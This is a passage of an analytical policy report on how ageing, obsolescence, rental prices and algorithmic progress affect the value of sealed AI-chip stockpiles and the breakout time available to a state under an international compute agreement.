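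Connection speed matters because chips that train one model together constantly exchange results. Nvidia's own link for this is NVLink. On the H100 it is about seven times as fast as PCIe 5.0, the standard connection inside computers at the time, according to ALLPCB, a circuit-board vendor's site that summarises some of Epoch AI's older research. NVLink joins eight chips in an H100 server and 72 in Nvidia's newer racks, so a large model can spread across many more chips before its data has to cross a slower network.

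### Four generations compared

Manufacturers' headline figures exaggerate progress between generations because they use different number formats. Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, is about four times as fast as an H100 when both work in 16 bits. The advertised figures differ by a factor of 50 because Rubin's 50,000 TFLOP/s is for running models in 4-bit arithmetic, while the H100's 989 is for 16-bit arithmetic. Manufacturers also double some advertised speeds by assuming that the chip can skip half the numbers as zeros.

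The speeds below come from Nvidia's published specifications and leave out that doubling. Rubin's power draw is approximate because it depends on how the chip is configured. The last row uses estimates from Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar*, which covers chips sold up to the end of 2025. The figure in the B200 column is for the GB200, the same kind of chip sold with an Nvidia processor.

| Measure | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) |
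|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, TFLOP/s | 312 | 989 | 2,250 | about 4,000 |
| 8-bit floating-point speed, TFLOP/s | none | 1,979 | 4,500 | about 17,500 |
| 4-bit floating-point speed, TFLOP/s | none | none | 9,000 | about 35,000 in training |
| Power, watts | 400 | 700 | 1,000 | about 1,800 |
| 16-bit TFLOP/s per watt | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.3 | about 2.2 |
| 8-bit TFLOP/s per watt | none | 2.8 | 4.5 | about 10 |
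| HBM, gigabytes | 80 | 80 | 180 | 288 |
| HBM speed, terabytes per second | 2.0 | 3.4 | 8 | 22 |
| NVLink speed, gigabytes per second | 600 | 900 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Operations per dollar, H100 in 2025 = 1 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.76 | no estimate |

An H100 lags behind Rubin about fourfold in 16-bit arithmetic and almost ninefold in 8-bit. In 16-bit work, Rubin is no more efficient per watt than the B200. Nearly all of its gain is in lower-precision arithmetic, which helps only developers whose training methods tolerate the rounding. An agreement that counts chips in H100-equivalents would have to specify the number format, or the parties could reach very different totals for the same warehouse.

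Epoch AI's price estimates have the same problem. They multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as wide gets the same score. The GB300, a later Blackwell chip, scores 2.33, well above the GB200. But most of its extra speed is in 4-bit arithmetic, so a developer who trains in 8 or 16 bits would see little of that gain.

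Profit margins also distort the comparison. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 and Amazon's Trainium2 scores 4.38, far above any Nvidia chip, but Epoch AI prices them at roughly what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its profit. A government that could order chips at cost would find an old Nvidia stockpile less attractive than these market prices imply.

### How quickly the gap widens

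A measure that improves by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At Epoch AI's rate of 49 per cent a year, operations per dollar double in 0.693 / 0.399, or 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives the same rate. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* estimates the growth in 16-bit speed per chip. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) estimates the growth in energy efficiency for leading chips, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates it for whole machines.

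| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Gain over ten years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 49% | 1.7 years | 54-fold | Epoch AI |
| 16-bit speed per chip | 36% | 2.3 years | 22-fold | Rahman |
| Operations per watt, leading chips | 40% | 2.1 years | 29-fold | Rahman |
| Operations per watt, AI supercomputers | 34% | 2.4 years | 19-fold | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |

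Between the A100 and Rubin, HBM capacity grew 3.6-fold in six years, doubling about every 3.2 years. HBM speed doubled about every 1.7 years, with much of the gain coming in the last step between generations, and NVLink speed doubled about every 2.3 years. These doubling times are calculated from the generation table, and each compares only two chips.

The ten-year gains are extrapolations, and small errors in the yearly rate compound. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for operations per dollar runs from 36 to 66 per cent a year, which gives a gain of between 22-fold and about 160-fold over a decade. The estimate also covers only three years of sales, but a comparison over nine years supports it. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2016, and is roughly 200 times as fast. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, which also works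 out at 49 per cent a year.

Price-performance improves unevenly. It rose by only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. A stockpile sealed just before a new generation would therefore look outdated much sooner than one sealed just after. If an agreement restricted chip design, as MIRI's draft would, the gap between stored and new chips might stop widening.

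Arithmetic speed alone can understate how far old chips fall behind. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, both of which have improved quickly in new designs. Old chips would therefore be a poorer substitute for a government that planned to run large numbers of AI agents than for one that wanted to train models. Similarly, *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, says that the largest models run best on the newest racks, but that H100s can still offer the best value for training.

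### Electricity for an old fleet

A government that wanted the 16-bit computing power of 10,000 B200s but had only older chips would need about 22,750 H100s or 72,100 A100s, assuming every chip reaches the same share of its theoretical speed. The B200s would draw 10 megawatts, the H100s 15.9 and the A100s 28.8. These figures cover only the accelerators, and servers, networking and cooling might add another 50%.

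Over a 30-day training run, the A100s would use about 13,600 megawatt-hours more than the B200s. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $1.4 million. Buying 10,000 B200s would cost several hundred million dollars, so a government that already owned the A100s would have no financial reason to leave them in storage.

A ten-year gap is harder to overcome. If efficiency keeps improving by 34 per cent a year, an old fleet will need about 19 times as much power as a new one to do the same work. Matching a 100-megawatt site would take nearly 1.9 gigawatts, about three times what Epoch AI estimated for the Stargate site at Abilene in 2026. A month's extra electricity would cost about $130 million, which a state could afford. The main difficulty would be finding a site with enough power for the chips, since Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about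 two years to build.

But a breakout does not have to match a new fleet. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month would need nearly 40,000 H100s, drawing about 28 megawatts, whether it took place now or in 2036.

### The dispute over how long chips keep their value

Investors have argued about obsolescence because it affects the reported profits of the largest technology companies. When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip, which accountants call depreciation. A $30,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to expenses if the company assumes a life of three years, but $5,000 a year if it assumes six. The longer assumption raises reported profits in the early years, but the company has to take a loss later if the chip stops earning money sooner than expected.

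In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, accused the big cloud companies of overstating the useful lives of their AI chips. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports that he called the practice "one of the most common frauds in the modern era" and estimated that it would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He argued that five or six years is too long because Nvidia now releases a new design about every year.

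Amazon had already cut the assumed life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five, starting in January 2025. In its annual report, it attributed the change to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. This is better evidence than Burry's estimate because the change lowered Amazon's reported profit. Still, five years is much longer than the one or two years between chip generations, and the change covered more than AI accelerators.

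Nvidia's answer was that old chips find new work. A chip that no longer suits the leading AI companies can run finished models for other customers, and later do scientific computing. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, published in December 2025 by a technology policy centre at Princeton University, argues that this resale market is too weak to justify lives of five or six years. The argument has several parts:

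- Nvidia's data-centre sales exceed $115 billion a year, and the buyers of older chips spend only a fraction of that.
- Each new generation lowers what anyone will pay for the one before, much as Tesla's cuts to new-car prices reduced the value of used Teslas by 25 to 30 per cent a year.
- Where power is scarce, an owner earns more by giving each kilowatt to a newer chip.
- A buyer of used chips needs a data centre, so the likely buyers are largely the same companies that want to sell.

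Princeton CITP cited falling rents as evidence. The hourly rent of an H100 had dropped from a peak of over $8 to around $2.50. On 17 December 2025, an index from the data company Silicon Data listed the H100 at $2.10 and the A100 at $1.35. Princeton CITP concluded that renters were paying little more than the cost of keeping the machines running.

That conclusion looks too strong. An H100 draws 0.7 kilowatts, or perhaps 1.4 with a generous allowance for the server, network and cooling. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 1.4 kilowatts costs about 14 cents an hour. Staff, buildings and repairs add more, but probably not enough to bring the total close to $2.10. Princeton CITP also cites a figure from Silicon Data that Blackwell chips are roughly 25 times as efficient. The B200 is only 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so the larger figure presumably includes gains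 from 4-bit arithmetic and bigger racks when running particular models.

Ma also reports that Alpine Macro, an investment research firm, expected old chips to last. In a note, the firm argued that demand for running models would keep them in use, that China would buy whatever it could get, and that Google was still running seven- and eight-year-old chips of its own design at full capacity. It added that better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. An A100 in sealed storage would gain from these improvements too, because programmers could develop them on other A100s, at least until Nvidia ended support.

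### Rents after the dispute

Rents for old chips rose in 2026, but the size of the increase depends on whether one uses contract, spot or advertised rates. A contract rate is the agreed price when a customer commits to rent for a fixed period. A spot rate is the current price for short-term use. An advertised rate is the price a provider lists publicly, whether or not anyone pays it.

Contract rates began to recover first. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 companies that rent chips or rent them out, and its midpoint for a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some H100 customers were renewing at the same rates they had signed two or three years earlier. The price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a range of $2.10 to $2.70 for April 2026, compared with $2.70 to $3.40 in the first half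 of 2023, so contract rates had recovered only part of their earlier fall.

The midpoint of H100 rents fell by about 44 per cent between early 2023 and October 2025. If rents had fallen as fast as operations per dollar improved, they would have dropped by about 63 per cent in two and a half years. So the H100 was losing value before the shortage, but more slowly than that trend implied.

Spot rates rose further in the summer. Ornn, which runs a trading platform for computing, recorded an H100 spot rate of $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026, up 22 per cent from $2.69 a month earlier (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). The same Korean news report warns that the rate had moved between the mid-$2 range and above $3 within 30 days. By mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put completed rentals at $2.74 and the median advertised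 rate at $3.53, based on 36 listings.

| Date | Type of rate | H100, dollars per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | One-year contract | 2.70–3.40 | SemiAnalysis |
| October 2025 | One-year contract | 1.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| December 2025 | Rental index | 2.10 | Silicon Data, cited by Princeton CITP |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | 2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| April 2026 | One-year contract | 2.10–2.70 | SemiAnalysis |
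| 7 September 2026 | Spot | 3.28 | Ornn, cited by 정 |
| 16 October 2026 | Completed rentals | 2.74 | EconoTimes |
| 12–18 October 2026 | Advertised | 3.53 | EconoTimes |

The $1.70 H100 rent from October 2025 is for a year's commitment and the $3.28 rent from September 2026 is not, so the two figures don't show that rents almost doubled. Customers usually pay more for flexibility. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investor newsletter based on company filings, finds that recent deals of three to six months bring in about $40 million per megawatt of capacity each year, compared with $9.7 million to $18.7 million for five-year deals. Advertised rates are also flawed because providers seldom change them. SemiAnalysis explains that when demand rises, on-demand capacity sells out long before the posted price moves.

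Long contracts for old chips are the strongest evidence against very short lives. In August 2026 CoreWeave, a large chip-rental company, disclosed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, the company had also rebooked a batch of H100s at 95 per cent of the original price when an earlier contract ended. Cape Fear Advisors quotes CoreWeave as saying it renewed A100s for three years at prices typical of one-year deals, probably under the contract that runs into 2029. The customer committed for three years without the usual discount for long contracts, which suggests it did not expect A100s to become much cheaper.

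Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) also found heavy demand for A100s. The share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74 to 90 per cent between March and September, even though providers listed 13 per cent more of them. Ornn also calculated that the A100 could run one open model more cheaply than the H100 could. The model uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each word, so memory speed may limit it more than arithmetic speed does, and the A100 trails the H100 by less in memory speed. But the cost comparison combines results from different test setups.

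Ornn's estimates of future prices are less favourable to newer chips. It prices a five-year A100 contract at 80 per cent of the one-month price, compared with 60 per cent for the H100 and 54 per cent for the B200. From those figures it calculates an implied rent for the fourth and fifth years of 47 per cent of the current one-month price for the H100 and 31 per cent for the B200. Ornn's analysts produce these prices and nobody is obliged to trade at them, but they imply that a B200 will lose about two-thirds of its rental value within a few years. The A100 holds its price better partly because it is already cheap.

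### Signs of a surplus in late 2026

The shortage began to ease in the autumn. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say that some AI start-ups have rented too many servers. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, relays reports that SpaceX cut its rents for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Parekh adds that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, which SpaceX is offering to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23 per cent below the market rate.

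These cuts followed a steep rise. The $5 asked for an H200 is still more than the $4.56 spot rate that Ornn recorded in early September, although asking prices and spot rates are not strictly comparable. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that in the week to 28 November rents rose for the H100, H200 and B200 and fell only for the B300, the newest of the four chips. JPMorgan forecast in June that shipments of new AI chips would grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. If they do, the added supply will make 2027 a better test of Princeton CITP's argument than 2026 was.

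Most of the people reporting these prices have a stake in them. SemiAnalysis sells price data to investors and arranges some of the deals it tracks. Ornn also sells data, and as a trading platform it benefits when people treat computing as something worth trading. Silicon Data sells price indexes and, according to its page for the *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, counts Bank of America and Citi among its investors. CoreWeave and Nvidia want lenders to believe that chips keep their value for a long time. Burry is a short seller, so he profits when share prices fall. Signed contracts are probably the most reliable evidence, because a customer has committed money, but CoreWeave chooses which ones to talk about.

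### Why an outdated chip can rise in price

When customers can rent as many new chips as they want, nobody will pay more per operation for an old one, so the rent of the new chip sets a ceiling on the rent of the old. In early September 2026, Ornn's spot rate for a B200 was $6.75. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so the ceiling for an H100 should have been about $2.97, and a little less after allowing for electricity. The actual rate was $3.28, about 10 per cent more per operation than for a B200, presumably because customers could not get enough B200s or did not need anything larger than an H100.

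New chips were scarce for several reasons. SemiAnalysis reports that demand from AI coding agents and image and video generators surged at the start of 2026, and that contract prices for some types of memory rose to four to five times those of a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of memory, and some operators delayed or cancelled orders. By March, customers had booked all the new capacity due before August or September. AI companies also renewed the leases on their old clusters, which kept those chips off the market. In November, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* still described demand as greater than supply.

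Scarce power had less effect than Princeton CITP expected. At the September rates, an H100 earned $4.69 for each kilowatt-hour the chip used and a B200 earned $6.75. An owner with limited power would earn 44 per cent more from B200s, which is a good reason to replace H100s when new chips are available, but not to switch the H100s off before then.

Government restrictions can have the same effect as a factory shortage. The H20 is a slowed-down chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. By Epoch AI's measure, it offers about half the performance per dollar of an A100, yet buyers spent around $18 billion on H20s between early 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. That measure doesn't fully account for the size and speed of the H20's memory, which make it good at running models. Still, few customers would have chosen it if they could have bought better chips at normal prices.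 Old accelerators could similarly hold their price under an agreement that limited the supply of new ones.

### Where price misjudges strategic value

Companies rent a chip if they expect to earn more from it than it costs, but a state in breakout would ask whether its chips could finish a particular run before others could stop it. At $3.28 an hour, renting 40,000 H100s for a month would cost just under $100 million, and under the earlier assumptions that is enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The chips would finish the run just as quickly if the rent fell to 30 cents, and many governments could still afford it at $30.

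Chips could lose market value even as they become more dangerous. If an agreement banned large training runs, AI companies would need fewer chips, and rents would probably fall. But each remaining chip would matter more to a government that meant to break the ban, because there would be fewer other sources of computing.

A high rental price can also make older chips seem more dangerous than they are. Many customers need only a few chips to run modest models, and A100s are good enough for that. Their demand is little evidence of whether 70,000 A100s could train a very large model. The A100s would need more servers, cables and floor space than newer chips with the same total computing power. The model would also have to be split among more chips, which would then spend more time communicating.

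## How ageing and obsolescence change breakout time

A sealed stockpile has an absolute value, which is the number of operations it can do in a given time, and a relative value, which is its share of all the computing power its owner could use. Ageing reduces both, but obsolescence reduces only the relative value, because faster chips elsewhere in the owner's fleet raise the total without slowing the stored H100s.

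In 2024, 100,000 H100s would have been one of the largest AI clusters in the world. In 2026, they would amount to only a fifth of the Abilene site, by Epoch AI's estimate, but they could still complete any training run they could have completed in 2024. The stockpile's absolute value determines whether a government could build a prohibited system from it alone, and its relative value determines how much longer a breakout would take without it.

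### The breakout calculation

Breakout time is the time needed to get the chips running plus the time they need for the computation:

T = R + C / (N × s × p)

Here T is the breakout time and R is the restart time. C is the number of operations the prohibited system requires, N is the number of sealed accelerators, s is the survival fraction, and p is the number of operations per second that each working accelerator achieves in practice.

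Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the theoretical speed, which gives an H100 a p of about 10¹⁵. If C is 10²⁶ and all 100,000 chips work, the computation takes 10⁶ seconds, or 11.6 days. The two illustrative survival cases for ten years of storage lengthen it as follows:

- With 86 per cent of the chips working, it takes 13.5 days.
- With 54 per cent working, it takes 21.5 days.

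Losing almost half the stockpile therefore delays the result by ten days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, would take under three hours with every chip and about five hours in the worse case.

Half the theoretical speed is hard to reach with a cluster of old chips. If the engineers could use only 16-bit arithmetic, at 40 per cent of the theoretical speed, the run would take 29 days with every chip working and 54 days with only the chips that still work in the worse case. Ageing multiplies the computing time, so it adds more days to a slow run than to a fast one.

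Dead chips also lengthen the restart, because technicians have to move working accelerators into complete servers. At 86 per cent survival, 100 technicians would need about 23 days. At 54 per cent, they would have to move about 18,000 accelerators and would need 45 days. The extra 22 days are more than twice the time that chip losses add to the training run. However, a government could hire 1,000 technicians and finish in less than five days.

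Much of the restart time does not depend on ageing. The 100,000 H100s would draw 70 megawatts, and perhaps 105 with servers, networking and cooling. If the chips are in crates and the owner has no suitable site, construction could take far longer than training. If restarting took two years, the difference between 11.6 and 21.5 days of computing would be little more than 1 per cent of the total. Negotiators who want a longer breakout time would gain more by separating the chips from their power and network equipment than by waiting for the chips to decay.

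### Why 10²⁶ operations

Nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence. The figure of 10²⁶ operations represents a leading model of 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports the same figure.

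In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on limiting computing power, since smaller and less closely watched clusters might be enough for a dangerous model. backslashN also quotes Anthropic as adding that many of the models used "considerably less". The total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its largest ones may have used more.

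If the prohibited system required ten times as much computing, 100,000 H100s would need 116 days with no losses and 215 days at 54 per cent survival. At a hundred times as much, they would need about 3.2 and 5.9 years. Ageing could therefore give other governments useful time if the system required an enormous amount of computing and the owner had no other chips, but it would give them only days for a model like those of 2026.

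### Experiments before the final run

Before the final training run in a breakout, researchers have to try out ideas on smaller models, and some of those ideas fail. According to Kaplan, computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though better methods have contributed more than larger runs to recent gains in capability.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how research depends on chips. In this model, which comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, progress in software is proportional to

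L^0.55 × K^0.45

where L is research labour and K is the computing power available for experiments. Cutting K to 54 per cent, with the same labour, would reduce the speed of research to 76 per cent. A research programme that would take a year with the full stockpile would then take nearly 16 months. At 86 per cent survival it would take just under 13 months.

So ageing could add months to the research but only days to the final run. The delay would be longer if AI systems did most of the research, because they would have to run on the same chips. If 54 per cent of the chips survived and L fell in proportion to K, the year-long programme would take more than 22 months.

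AI already does a considerable share of this work. According to Tadepalli, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, attributed 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Tadepalli himself puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, and the extra chips account for part of the speed-up. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

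A government could also do much of its research before it broke any seals. The MIRI draft allows training runs below 10²² FLOP without approval, and a government might hide larger experiments or reuse research from before the agreement. It would then need the stockpile mainly for the last stage, when losing chips would delay it least.

### How algorithmic progress makes old chips more potent

The number of operations in the breakout calculation, C, falls as researchers find better methods. A sealed H100 can therefore become more useful in storage, even though its speed stays the same. Call a stockpile's potency the speed at which it could train a model of a given capability. After t years, its potency relative to the day of sealing is

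(1 − d)^t × (1 − r) × g^t

where d and r are the storage and restart losses from the survival model and g is the yearly gain in efficiency. If g is 1.3, the same operations achieve 1.3 times as much each year.

Potency grows each year if the share of chips that survive (1 − d) times the efficiency gain (g) is greater than 1. If g is 1.3, potency falls only if storage destroys more than 23 per cent of the chips each year. Malik's military data, combined with Titan's failure rate, implied a very wide range of yearly losses, but even the top of that range was only 8 per cent.

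If a stockpile loses 5 per cent of its chips each year and 10 per cent of the remainder at restart, while better methods bring a 1.3-fold gain each year, it would be about 7.4 times as potent after ten years as when it was sealed. Only 54 per cent of its chips would work, but they could match a 10²⁶ FLOP run from the year of sealing in about a day and a half. The better methods would make up for the restart loss in about six months.

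The gain of 1.3-fold is an assumption, and measured rates are much higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the computing needed for a given capability has been falling about sixfold a year. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then estimated how much extra computing raises the score by comparing models within three of Meta's Llama families, since the models in each family share a training method but differ in size. They attributed the rest of the improvement among leading models to better methods.

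The sixfold figure is very uncertain because it relies on only three model families. Llama 2 implies a fourfold gain each year, and Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold gain. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the most efficient methods instead of those with the highest scores, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

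Catching up with an existing capability may be faster than reaching a new one. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, another LessWrong post, argues for a roughly sixtyfold yearly efficiency gain in that case. A commenter objected that the result depends heavily on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers probably used a lot of computing to make up for inefficient methods. That is a good reason not to apply this rate to AI in general, but a government trying to copy a wastefully trained older model might see savings of that size.

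The table compares several rates of progress. The last column assumes five years of storage, with a yearly loss of 5 per cent and a restart loss of 10 per cent.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Yearly chip loss that would cancel it | Potency after five years, at sealing = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07-fold | 7% | 0.98 |
| 1.3-fold | 23% | 2.6 |
| 3-fold, the figure in the MIRI draft | 67% | about 170 |
| 6-fold, Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 83% | about 5,400 |

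The two largest results are not forecasts, since nobody knows whether such rapid gains could continue for five years. But if methods improve at anything close to recent rates, the gains would outweigh any plausible loss of chips.

### How far a research ban would slow the gains

The MIRI draft would ban research that makes AI training more efficient. Scher and colleagues think such a ban is enforceable partly because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview researchers, and whistleblowers could report secret work. Permitted medium-sized training runs would have to use approved methods, so an unfamiliar technique in one would be evidence of banned research.

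Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of what a ban could achieve. If a ban removed 99 per cent of the computing available for experiments but left the number of researchers unchanged, progress would slow to about an eighth of its former rate, and a sixfold yearly gain would shrink to about 1.25-fold. If the ban also removed 90 per cent of the research labour, the gain would be about 1.07-fold, and a 5 per cent yearly loss would nearly cancel it. However, nobody has tested the formula on cuts this large, and it leaves out the possibility that new ideas become harder to find.

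An assumed gain of 1.3-fold a year therefore corresponds to a ban that works quite well, with room for an occasional breakthrough. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, according to an earlier estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A single secret discovery of that size could matter more for a sealed stockpile than ten years of slow progress. Combined with ten years of progress at 1.07-fold a year, it would raise efficiency about 14-fold, the same total as ten years of steady progress at 1.3-fold.

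Under Plan A, the deal described in *AI 2040*, companies could keep looking for better methods but would have to publish them, and the consortium that runs the deal would ban the use of any it judged too dangerous. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that a government leaving the deal could adopt all the forbidden methods almost at once. Plan A would be the most favourable arrangement for the owner of old chips, because other people would have done the research and published it.

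### Whether new methods work on old chips

Some improvements, such as better training data, would work on an H100 straight away. Others depend on particular hardware. A method that trains in 4-bit arithmetic makes a Blackwell chip faster but not an H100, which lacks that format. A design that constantly moves data among 72 closely linked chips would run badly on servers that link only eight.

The sixfold estimate probably excludes most of the gains that an H100 would miss. Ho and colleagues count the operations needed to reach a capability, not the time or money. If a developer switches to 4-bit arithmetic and the chip runs twice as fast, the number of operations stays about the same, so the speedup doesn't count as algorithmic progress. However, a method may reduce the number of operations only in models too large for old chips to train efficiently, and the estimate would include that gain.

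Scale could also limit the benefit. Ho and colleagues assume that a new method saves the same proportion of operations in small and large runs, but they did not have enough data to test this. If large runs benefit more, a small stockpile would gain less than the headline rate implies.

If only half of a 1.3-fold yearly gain carried over to old chips, measured on a logarithmic scale, the effective gain would be 1.14-fold. A yearly chip loss of 12 per cent would cancel that gain, but the losses in both survival cases are lower. Half of a threefold gain would be 1.73-fold, and it would take a yearly loss of 42 per cent to cancel it.

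Governments might try to make new methods less portable. Forethought suggests keeping secret projects from benefiting by favouring methods that work only at large scale, and by designing software and hardware together so that the software runs very inefficiently on other chips. These measures would also make a sealed stockpile less useful if its chips were the wrong type. They would be harder to apply if the permitted data centres still used H100s, because engineers would keep writing good software for the same model of chip that was in storage.

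### If production stops, holds steady or grows

The stockpile's relative value depends mostly on what happens to chip production after sealing. Suppose an owner's active and sealed chips initially have the same total computing power, storage destroys 1 per cent of the sealed chips each year, and the restart destroys another 5 per cent.

If all production stops, ageing would increase the stockpile's relative value, because chips in use would wear out faster than chips in storage and nobody could replace them. At a failure rate of 4 per cent a year, close to Titan's, about 82 per cent of the active chips would still work after five years, compared with 90 per cent of the sealed ones. The stockpile would then make up 53 per cent of the owner's computing power, rising to 56 per cent after ten years.

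Production might instead continue, but only to replace worn-out chips. If the agreement caps total operations per second, the active fleet keeps the same computing power and the stockpile's share falls slightly, to 47 per cent after five years. A cap on the number of chips alone would allow capacity to grow, even though it appeared to hold it steady. If the owner replaced a fifth of its active chips each year and new chips kept getting 36 per cent faster annually, the active fleet would have about 13 times its original computing power after ten years, and the stockpile's share would be about 6 per cent.

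If the owner sealed its retired chips instead of destroying them, a fifth of the original active fleet would enter the stockpile each year, and the stockpile would roughly double in five years.

In the third case, production keeps growing and active capacity doubles every year. Epoch AI recently estimated that the world's computing capacity grows faster than this, by a factor of 2.6 a year. After five years, the owner would have 32 times its original active capacity, and the stockpile would make up 3 per cent of the total, falling to less than 0.1 per cent after ten years.

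By then, however, most of the breakout risk would come from the new chips. If the original fleet was equivalent to 100,000 H100s, the active fleet after five years would be equivalent to 3.2 million and could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under nine hours. Unsealing the old chips would shorten the run by only about a quarter of an hour.

### How long it takes to replace destroyed chips

Destroying the stockpile delays a breakout by the time the owner would need to obtain equivalent chips, unless its active fleet is already large enough. Where chip factories have shut down, replacing the chips could take years. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) describes AI chip production as the main constraint on the growth of computing power and says that building more manufacturing capacity takes years, even with a working industry. If governments had also dismantled the factories and their suppliers,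 the "decade or more" that Scher and colleagues suggest would be a reasonable guess for the delay.

If the agreement permits production only of replacement chips, and yearly output equals a fifth of the active fleet, rebuilding a stockpile as large as that fleet would take five years. The owner would have to go without replacements during that time. A government that had left the agreement could ignore the cap, so the delay would depend on how much spare capacity its factories had.

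With output doubling every year, the factories would need about 11 days to make 100,000 H100-equivalents during the sixth year. Each chip takes months to make, but a large factory always has some near completion.

| Production | Stockpile's share after five years | Time to replace it | Effect of destroying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped, factories dismantled | 53% | Perhaps ten years or more | Could remove most of the material for a large breakout |
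| Replacement only, total operations capped | 47% | About five years at the permitted rate | Roughly halves the owner's computing power |
| Doubling each year | 3% | About 11 days of factory output | Adds minutes to the final run |

These times assume that the owner controls the factories or can buy their output. Only a few countries can make advanced chips, and they could refuse to sell to a government in breakout. A state without its own factories might therefore be unable to replace a sealed stockpile, even while production elsewhere grew rapidly. The stockpile might also be irreplaceable if the owner's active chips are in another country or depend on a rival's permission, because breakout time depends on the computing power the owner could actually use.

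### The dry tinder objection to Plan A

The deal in the AI Futures Project's Plan A holds back new training methods from about 2030 but lets the world's stock of chips keep growing. Most gains in capability then come from more computing power, and the project considers such gains easier to make safe.

Forethought compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then building large structures out of dry tinder to study the fire. The fire is an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI systems design better AI systems, and the tinder is the accumulated computing power. The plan's figures imply that the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the plan's estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the resulting explosion would therefore be about 25 times as fast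 as it would have been without the build-up. If the deal collapsed in 2040, it would be about 600 times as fast. A year of progress could take two weeks after a collapse in 2033, or about a day after one in 2040.

A shorter explosion would leave other governments less time to respond. More countries and companies would also own enough chips to start one, so each would have more reason to fear that somebody else would move first.

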